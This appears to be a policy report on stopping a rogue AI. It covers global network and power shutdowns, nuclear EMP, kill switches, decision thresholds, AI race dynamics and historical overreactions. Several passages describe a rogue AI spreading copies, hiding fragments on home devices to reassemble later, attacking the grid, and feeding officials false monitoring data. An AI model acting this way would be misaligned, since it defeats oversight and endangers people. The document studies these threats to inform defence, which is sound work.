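The study describes a worst case, in which the loss is global and nobody restores industry before the stocks run out, but it probably still understates how far yields would fall. It has no data on improved crop varieties, which the researchers expect makes the losses look smaller. Comparing different farms as they are today is also a problem, because farmers who have always worked without tractors have draught animals, hand tools and the skill to use them. A farmer whose tractor has just run out of fuel may have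 none of these.

A fall in yields also does not translate directly into deaths, because much of the maize and soybean crop feeds animals and people could eat it instead. But the study measures only crop yields. People would still have to harvest the food by hand and get it to cities without fuel or refrigeration, and many could die from a lack of clean water or medicine before the first harvest came in.

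The death toll could easily be large enough for a global catastrophe, but extinction seems unlikely. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions would cope with global disasters, predicts that places that use little fertiliser or pesticide would keep producing about as much food as they do now. It also finds that local wood could replace some other fuels, and that stockpiles of critical industrial goods could give people time to find substitutes. Once engineers had removed the AI agent, the attacks on the grid would stop, and the outcome would depend largely on whether they could rebuild it before the stockpiles ran out.

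## Shutting down networks and power to stop a rogue AI

If nobody could find all the copies of a runaway AI system, governments might cut off networks or power around the world, which could do far more harm than the system had done.

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three last resorts: nuclear detonations in space, a global internet shutdown, and AI programs that attack the rogue AI. He picked them because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to use them alone at short notice. He assumes that the rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

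### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components attached to it.

One explosion produces more than three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would have to space out the detonations because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

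This would help only if the United States had enough suitable warheads and the pulse damaged the machines that the AI depends on. That damage is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded too. Power lines are more exposed, and a slower part of the pulse might do catastrophic damage to them. The attack could therefore destroy the grid that everyone relies on but leave the AI's chips intact.

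The AI would also lose electricity, but Vermeer points out that the attack must harm the AI more than it harms people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled the computers and communications they needed to fight it. They might then wait a year or more for new transformers, and a blackout that long would affect the food supply.

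Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from launching their own weapons. Vermeer warns that the attack would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" unless the United States had credibly explained itself first, and he thinks even friendly countries might respond. He doubts that all these conditions could be met at once. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

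### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet might stop a rogue AI's copies from spreading and working together, though it would not destroy the AI. One way to shut it down is to attack routing, the system that directs data from one network to the next. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to take control of almost all of these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably outside the country.

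It would be easier to shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. This could easily hurt people more than the AI, because most people would be unable to reach their bank's website, while an AI that kept its own list of numerical addresses could carry on.

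Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and some key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private lines. He thinks a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in the time available.

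Any of these methods would hurt people everywhere, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water all depend on the internet. People would also have to hunt down the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet to coordinate.

### AI against AI

Vermeer's third option comes in two forms. "Digital vermin" would break into computers, copy themselves and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

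Digital vermin would help only if they could adapt fast enough to compete with the rogue AI, and they would harm the owners of the computers they occupied. Doctors may be unable to open patients' records, for example, if vermin keep a hospital's server busy with useless calculations. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin an off switch but regards it as optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without an off switch, the vermin could keep spreading after the rogue AI was gone.

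A hunter/killer AI would be more precise than a shutdown. But to defeat the rogue AI, it might need just as much independence, and its makers could then lose control of it too. It would have a big advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

Vermeer considers AI tools the most likely of the three options to work, though they are still speculative. He suggests that governments could use them first, then shut down the internet, and use the nuclear pulse last. The tools would need to come before the shutdown because any that spread over the internet could not follow the rogue AI once the internet was down.

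### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 also covers less drastic steps. It sorts incidents by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict:

- **Class 0:** people can stop the AI without disrupting more than a single data centre.
- **Class 1:** they have to shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2:** they have to shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and factories, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to avert an existential outcome.

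The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably be Class 0, because OpenAI could shut down its models by itself.

The right response also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. An adversarial system would adapt, so he recommends graduated escalation, in which each harsher step needs approval from more senior officials and stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

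He mostly rules out automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm would do so much damage. But he makes an exception for cases where the AI has taken away people's ability to order a shutdown, when a trigger with an extreme threshold might be useful. Such a trigger resembles Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died, and has a similar weakness, because an ordinary communications failure could look like the loss of human control.

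A shutdown could also last a long time. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might hide pieces of itself on phones and home computers, along with a small program that would read the news and reassemble the pieces once governments relaxed their measures. People would therefore have to remove every copy or replace the machines before restoring service. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find every version of one model on its own computers. Searching the world's computers would take far longer, and a blackout lasting that long could kill more people than the AI had.

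### Deciding on uncertain evidence

Officials would probably have to decide on a shutdown before they knew whether the threat was real. In an invented example, an alarm suggests that an AI system is about to kill everyone, roughly 8 billion people. A worldwide shutdown would kill 100 million people, mostly through hunger and lack of medical care. If the threat is real, the shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping the AI. The table shows the expected deaths.

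| | Threat is real | Threat is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Shut down** | 4.05 billion | 100 million |
| **Wait** | 8 billion | 0 |

As in the choice between mobilising against China and cooperating with it, the threshold for acting depends on the relative costs of the two errors. Let *F* be the deaths from shutting down for a false threat, here 100 million, and *W* the extra deaths from waiting when the threat is real, here 3.95 billion. To minimise expected deaths, officials should shut down when the probability that the threat is real is greater than

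*F* / (*F* + *W*)

which is about 2.5 per cent. The threshold rises to about 22 per cent if the shutdown would kill a billion people, and to about 20 per cent if it would kill 100 million but had only one chance in twenty of working. Vermeer's doubts about whether his options would work are therefore also a reason to demand better evidence before using them.

Suppose that one in a thousand suspicious incidents is a real threat, and that a test detects 95 per cent of real threats but also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases. After an alarm, the probability of a real threat is about 9 per cent. This is above the 2.5 per cent threshold, so by this reasoning the officials should shut down, even though more than nine times in ten they would kill 100 million people when there was no real threat.

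A second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to 90 per cent if it also gave an alarm, and lower it to about 0.5 per cent if it did not. If the second test takes a day, waiting for it is worthwhile as long as the shutdown's chance of success, initially 50 per cent, does not fall below about 39 per cent. But the AI might have broken into both monitoring systems, and a hostile government could fake an alarm to get its rival to shut down its own power grid.

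For anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, waiting is far worse, so a lower probability of extinction is enough to justify a shutdown. That threshold stays above zero because a shutdown could itself lead to a permanent collapse. If extinction and permanent collapse are equally bad and outweigh everything else, the threshold is roughly the chance that the shutdown causes a permanent collapse divided by the chance that it stops the AI. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse and an even chance of stopping the AI, the threshold is about 2 per cent.

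Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, that an incident should justify a class of measures when it does about as much damage as the measures would. This fits the calculation above if officials are certain that the threat is real and that the shutdown will work. However, the rule has to refer to the damage officials expect, because an AI that had already killed 100 million people might be too strong to stop. For Class 2 he also wants "extremely high-confidence verification", which is far stricter than 2.5 per cent. That seems right for a nuclear pulse, which might not work and could start a nuclear war. For a shutdown that was likely to work, officials who insisted on near-certainty could wait too long, and Gruetzemacher doubts that they could get such confidence quickly.

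### Shutting down less

Most incidents should not require a large-scale shutdown. Vermeer told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and could be enough for the kind of incident seen so far. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident. Disconnecting one chip, for example, does much less collateral damage than disconnecting a data centre.

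*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps, in order, for stopping a moderately dangerous AI in a known place. People first try to detect the problem, then revoke the AI's passwords or network access, shut down the model, and shut down the data centre. If these fail, the government can force network companies to disconnect the data centre, and only then cut its power from the grid. The paper puts the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly step. A regional power cut could also leave homes without electricity and still not stop the AI, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

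The steps can also fail together. A capable AI might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that they see no reason to order one. Even without deception, American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly, according to Colgan and colleagues. This legal limit reduces the risk of a hasty shutdown, but if narrow measures are not ready when officials need them, the AI has more time to spread until only broad measures are left.

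The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the American government a narrower power. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Those thresholds may be reasonable for shutting down one company's model, but they would be far too low for shutting down a country's electricity.

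Even switching off only the AI could become harmful as more people depend on it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. If hospitals and electricity companies could not work without a particular model, switching it off would damage infrastructure even if nobody deliberately cut the power. Vermeer also told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, since a shutdown disrupts their operations and could put them behind their competitors.

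A national kill switch would also do little about copies abroad. The British government rejected one in September 2026, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

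### Preparing people for a shutdown

Gruetzemacher proposes limiting collateral damage by making countries more resilient. If a country stockpiles food and medicine and has backup power for essential services, fewer people will die in a shutdown, and leaders who know this are more likely to order one when it is necessary. He suggests starting with food because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work.

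In the invented example, preparations that cut a shutdown's death toll from 100 million to 10 million would lower the threshold for acting from 2.5 to about 0.25 per cent. Officials would order more shutdowns, including more mistaken ones. This would still be an improvement if they weighed the harms correctly, because they would order extra shutdowns only where acting had become the better choice. But a government that wanted an excuse to cut off its citizens' internet would also find one more easily.

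Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter AI systems, since a system considering a takeover would have more reason to fear a shutdown. But he notes that a system that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Backup generators save lives at hospitals and waterworks, but they may also keep a rogue AI running in a data centre after the grid has gone down. One solution is to make sure people can switch off the data centre's generators by hand. Gruetzemacher recommends that all large-scale power generation have a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass through a cyberattack alone.

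Preparations in one country do not protect people elsewhere. A rich country with large stockpiles could shut down the global internet with only modest harm to itself, while most of the deaths might be in poorer countries that had no stockpiles and no say in the decision. If its leaders considered only the harm to their own citizens, they would act on evidence that was far too weak. Vermeer recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, so that each could shut down the systems on its own territory and nobody would have to attempt a global shutdown alone.

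## Race dynamics after a shock: Sputnik and the United States–China AI rivalry

A contained episode shows rival developers that advanced AI systems are hard to control, which is a reason to slow down. But it also shows them that somebody has built a powerful one, which is a reason to hurry. If developers mostly hurry, a contained episode makes an uncontained one more likely.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

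On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which weighed 84 kilograms. A month later it launched a second, which weighed half a tonne and carried a dog. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, when the rocket rose about a metre and exploded on live television.

Americans correctly inferred that a rocket this powerful could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but they overestimated how many such rockets the Soviet Union would soon have. In 1958 American intelligence thought there might be 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a supposed Soviet lead, the "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the intelligence agencies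 cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four, fewer than the United States had.

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap from the start, because American spy planes had found no sign that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in large numbers. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and he could not use their photographs to calm the public without admitting to the flights.

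Some of the US response to Sputnik was useful regardless of Soviet capabilities. The United States founded NASA, put about a billion dollars into education, and set up the research agency that later built the forerunner of the internet. It also built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and agreed with its allies to station medium-range missiles in Europe, some of which went to Turkey. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement. Khrushchev had other motives, and both countries would have built long-range missiles without Sputnik. Still, the reaction to a harmless satellite contributed to what was probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

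Arms control came later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They first limited their numbers of long-range missiles in 1972, 15 years after Sputnik, which was possible partly because satellites let each side count the other's launchers.

Sputnik is an imperfect comparison for a contained AI episode because it was a success rather than an accident. A closer match is the accident of October 1960, when a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed around a hundred people, including the head of the missile forces. The government hid the disaster and, because it feared falling behind, flew the same type of missile less than four months later.

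### A model of racing teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

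A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. Enmity is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team will therefore cut corners if

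*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *d*/*e*

So the leader can afford a safety level of *d*/*e* and no more (or 1, if *d*/*e* is larger than 1).

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, raising safety by a small amount *x* makes a win worth *x* more. Each team wins half the time, so the expected gain is *x*/2. Raising safety also cuts the chance of winning by *x*/μ, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more than a loss. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*), again capped at 1.

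With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know the capabilities, it depends on the lead:

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can relax, but close races are more common. The lead is below 0.5 three times out of four, and the average chance of disaster over all possible leads is 67 per cent. The paper therefore concludes that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

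If a laboratory's agents break into another company, everyone learns roughly how capable those agents are. Rivals who had thought themselves far behind or far ahead may then find that the race is close.

The model assumes that teams already know how dangerous their AI is, so it leaves out the warning that an episode also gives. To add the warning, suppose that the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and both teams wrongly believe that an AI built with no safety would cause a disaster only half the time. The trailing team then values a reckless win at 0.5, at least as much as it could get by losing. It would drop all safety to win, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3 without losing the race, and the true chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If both teams learn the truth from an episode, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

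But if enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 both before and after the lesson. Teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster have no reason to become more cautious when they learn that a disaster is more likely. Some governments may come close to this view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

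The model has one race with one winner, and its teams can't negotiate with, inspect or attack one another. Real rivals can do all three, so the results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

### American players facing a Chinese lead

RAND's crisis exercises suggest how officials might react to news of a rival's capability. In Cyber Surprise, which RAND reported on in March 2026, players responding to a Chinese lead in AI favoured the aggressive option of acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model and building an American equivalent. In Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND published in October 2025, Smith and colleagues found that players who thought being first would give a country a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively than those who did not.

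These players were reacting to a rival's success rather than to an accident. After an accident in a Chinese laboratory, American officials would have to weigh the same lead against evidence that China could not control its system. Stealing the model would be unlikely to make the United States safer, because it would then have a system that had already escaped once, and American engineers would know less about its faults than the people who trained it.

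### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the threat of sabotage could restrain the race, as do his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

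Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of ways to do this:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
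2. Covertly steal the model, degrade its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that a country expecting such attacks would not seek dominance. The resulting standoff could postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control.

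A contained episode could disturb that standoff. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into American companies and China then stopped them, American officials would learn that the laboratory had a powerful system and weak safeguards, and they could expect the project to resume. They would see attacking it first as self-defence, and might find this easier to justify to allies than attacking a project that had never gone wrong. The days after the episode would also be a good time for covert sabotage, since engineers already dealing with one malfunction might not suspect an outsider of causing the next. If China discovered the sabotage, it would see it as an attack on a country that had just contained its own accident.

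Laboratories would have another reason to hide accidents if admitting to one could invite sabotage. Sabotage could also cause a loss of control. An attacker who corrupts training data to weaken a model might also make it less predictable.

### Criticisms of the sabotage proposal

One criticism of deterrence is that countries cannot see progress inside a rival's data centre as they can see a missile launch from space. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that governments could both miss a dangerous project and attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, since breaking into a workplace messaging service or an employee's phone is often enough. They also suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would check a rival's code and report only whether it followed the rules, though they call that idea speculative.

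Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that does not attack can expect peace, whereas under MAIM a country would have to attack first, over a project that has harmed nobody yet, and the victim might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by making the escalation ladder known in advance, putting data centres far from cities, and improving cyberweapons as an alternative to bombing. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

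Sabotage might also fail, because a country could hide copies of its model or protect its computers. Proponents reply that training needs huge data centres, which are vulnerable to missiles above ground and take three to five times as long to build underground. This is convincing for projects that need data centres of that size, but less so if future methods need fewer chips.

These replies partly conflict. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, but the safest attacks look like ordinary bugs. An attack that a laboratory doesn't notice may delay its work, but it gives the laboratory's government no reason to show restraint. There is also no agreement on how serious an accident must be to justify sabotage, so a government might treat an episode like July's as either a routine security failure or proof of an unacceptable risk.

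Some strategists put less weight on which country leads. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends both diplomatic channels with China and an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. Policymakers could easily prepare for both diplomacy and intervention, but intervening would probably close the diplomatic channels.

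### What rivals did after July 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work after the break-in at Hugging Face, but only briefly. On 25 July, the day OpenAI stopped training the research model behind the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrival of the singularity "hugely positive" on a podcast, according to the University of Sydney. On 3 September, about six weeks after admitting responsibility, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI that week over how fast the race could safely go.

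There is little evidence from China. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that President Xi Jinping gave a major speech presenting China as the leader of a new global AI order one day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. CSIS reads the speech as a declaration that China means to dominate the race. That reading may be right, but officials do not usually write such a speech in a day, so the break-in probably had little to do with it. The two governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests some willingness to cooperate.

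American officials thought the race was close. In July, Defense One (2026) quoted an estimate that China was three to five months behind. In the racing model, a lead this small is dangerous, and a two-week pause would use up a noticeable part of it.

Even if both countries sped up after July, the incident might not be the reason. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) had already predicted that the race would intensify as the technology advanced. Another possible cause is small wars, which Kempkey and colleagues think are likely to accelerate military competition by showing what AI can do on the battlefield.

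### The proposals for shared limits

By the end of November, the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people choose to build AI. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, a delay that could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model until at least January (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz, 2026).

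Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

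OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

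On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return and offered to work together on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubts that a limit on perplexity would be enough by itself. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks laboratories could game the measure, and a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. The July incident supports his doubt, because a perplexity score would not have revealed the research model's persistence or teamwork.

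The racing model also suggests a problem with any shared yardstick, since it lets each laboratory see how close its rivals are. Companies evidently worry about this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Such secrecy may keep rivals from racing harder, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether a company is keeping its promises. Independent evaluators could instead see the evidence and publish only whether a laboratory is within the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, though it also proposes to publish some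 measures of the company's pace.

### How to tell restraint from racing

A company determined to win might still call for shared limits, because limits would bind its rivals too, so such calls are weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the November proposal, also argues that competition drives progress and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security, both of which are reasons to race.

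Steps that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's waiting period seems a smaller sacrifice, since it lasts 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news (Parekh 2026, *AI*), so investors apparently did not expect the company to fall far behind its competitors. The postponed training run is a larger sacrifice, but it was not a direct response to an accident. Amodei said that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment, and he did not attribute the delay to a specific security incident (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

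The 2026 record contains real restraint, but most of it was brief, voluntary and limited to individual companies. A stronger test would be whether a company holds back a finished model while a rival is selling a comparable one. If it releases the model as soon as the rival does, the earlier delay was probably just part of the race. Another test is whether the companies agree on a number for the first limit and let an outside party check it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary, which would go further than any promise between companies.

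The hardest test is whether China would accept the same limits. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses fail because armed forces want the abilities that make a model dangerous, and because each side suspects the other of continuing in secret. Their objection applies to the November proposals as they stand, since neither company can verify what a Chinese laboratory does. Satellites made it possible to verify Cold War treaties on missile numbers, but nothing comparable yet exists for monitoring what happens inside a data centre.

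## Costly reactions to disasters: September 11 and Fukushima

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda terrorists crashed four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation. In both cases the reaction probably killed more people than the attack or the meltdown. The reaction to a contained AI episode could likewise kill more people than the episode itself, because deleting the AI system would not reverse what frightened people and governments decide to do in response.

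### Driving instead of flying

Many Americans avoided planes after the attacks, and some of them drove instead. This was a bad trade, since driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimates that it cost about 1,600 lives in a year. He compared monthly figures from before and after the attacks:

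- Airline passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent fewer in December.
- Road traffic had been growing by 0.9 per cent a year. It grew by about 3 per cent in the year after the attacks. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, growth jumped from 1 to 5.2 per cent in the last three months of 2001.
- There were more fatal crashes than usual in each of the next 12 months. Traffic growth and crashes then fell back to normal at the same time.

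Gigerenzer estimated the usual number of fatal crashes by taking each month's average for 1996 to 2000 and adding nine, because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before September. Over the 12 months, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this estimate, or 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per crash.

Gigerenzer points out that this is six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. But it is only about half of all the deaths in the attacks, so the extra driving alone did not do more harm than the terrorists.

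The timing is good evidence that the attacks caused the extra deaths, but nobody recorded which drivers had given up a flight. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to an earlier version of Gigerenzer's work, raises the question of whether he committed an ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Some of the victims may have been on ordinary local trips. Deaths per mile also rose in late 2001, so extra driving can't be the whole explanation. Stress may have made people drive worse. Some people may also have avoided flying because of the new security queues rather than out of fear. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Other researchers, using a different baseline, estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the first three months, about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period.

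Fear did not have this result everywhere, because the harm from avoiding something depends on what people do instead. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal accidents also fell. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and better public transport. In the United States after September 11, driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant, which mattered more than how close a state was to New York. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found that people used the underground less after the London bombings of July 2005 and linked this to bicycle accidents.

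### Security spending, surveillance and war

Americans were flying again within a few years, but the government's reaction lasted much longer. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined the increase in American spending on domestic security, about $75 billion a year. They calculated that to be worth the money, it would have to prevent more than four attacks a day, each as damaging as the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would have been if it had exploded.

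That result depends heavily on the size of the attack. September 11 may have cost around $200 billion, so preventing one attack like it every two or three years would also justify the spending. Preventing that many still seems unlikely, but someone who fears a terrorist nuclear bomb could reasonably accept a much lower rate of success.

Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks. Among other changes, the act made it easier for investigators to get business records, and the government later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The loss of privacy is hard to measure, but the attacks clearly caused the law to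 pass when it did.

The wars did by far the most harm. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that violence directly killed more than 900,000 people, including over 400,000 civilians, in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen up to 2023. Including deaths from causes such as hunger, disease and ruined hospitals, the project's total is at least 4.5 million. Nobody counted those indirect deaths, and the project assumed about four for each direct death, based on the average in other wars.

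The attacks contributed to these wars to different degrees. The United States almost certainly would not have invaded Afghanistan without them. Iraq's government had little to do with September 11, but as *Will there be warning shots?* recounts, some American officials already wanted to topple it and used the attacks as an excuse. Syria's civil war grew out of an uprising in 2011 and might have happened anyway. But the war in Afghanistan alone directly killed more than 170,000 people, over 50 times as many as the attacks.

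It is harder to say how much of this was overreaction. Al-Qaeda was based in Afghanistan and could have struck again, so some military response was reasonable. The case against invading Iraq is much stronger, because the invasion did little to prevent another September 11.

### The evacuation and power shortages in Japan

About 160,000 people left the area around the Fukushima plant. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, including the stress of displacement, interrupted medical care and hurried moves from hospitals and nursing homes. Local panels decide which deaths to include. Fear of radiation did not cause all of these deaths, because some of the victims would have lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami anyway.

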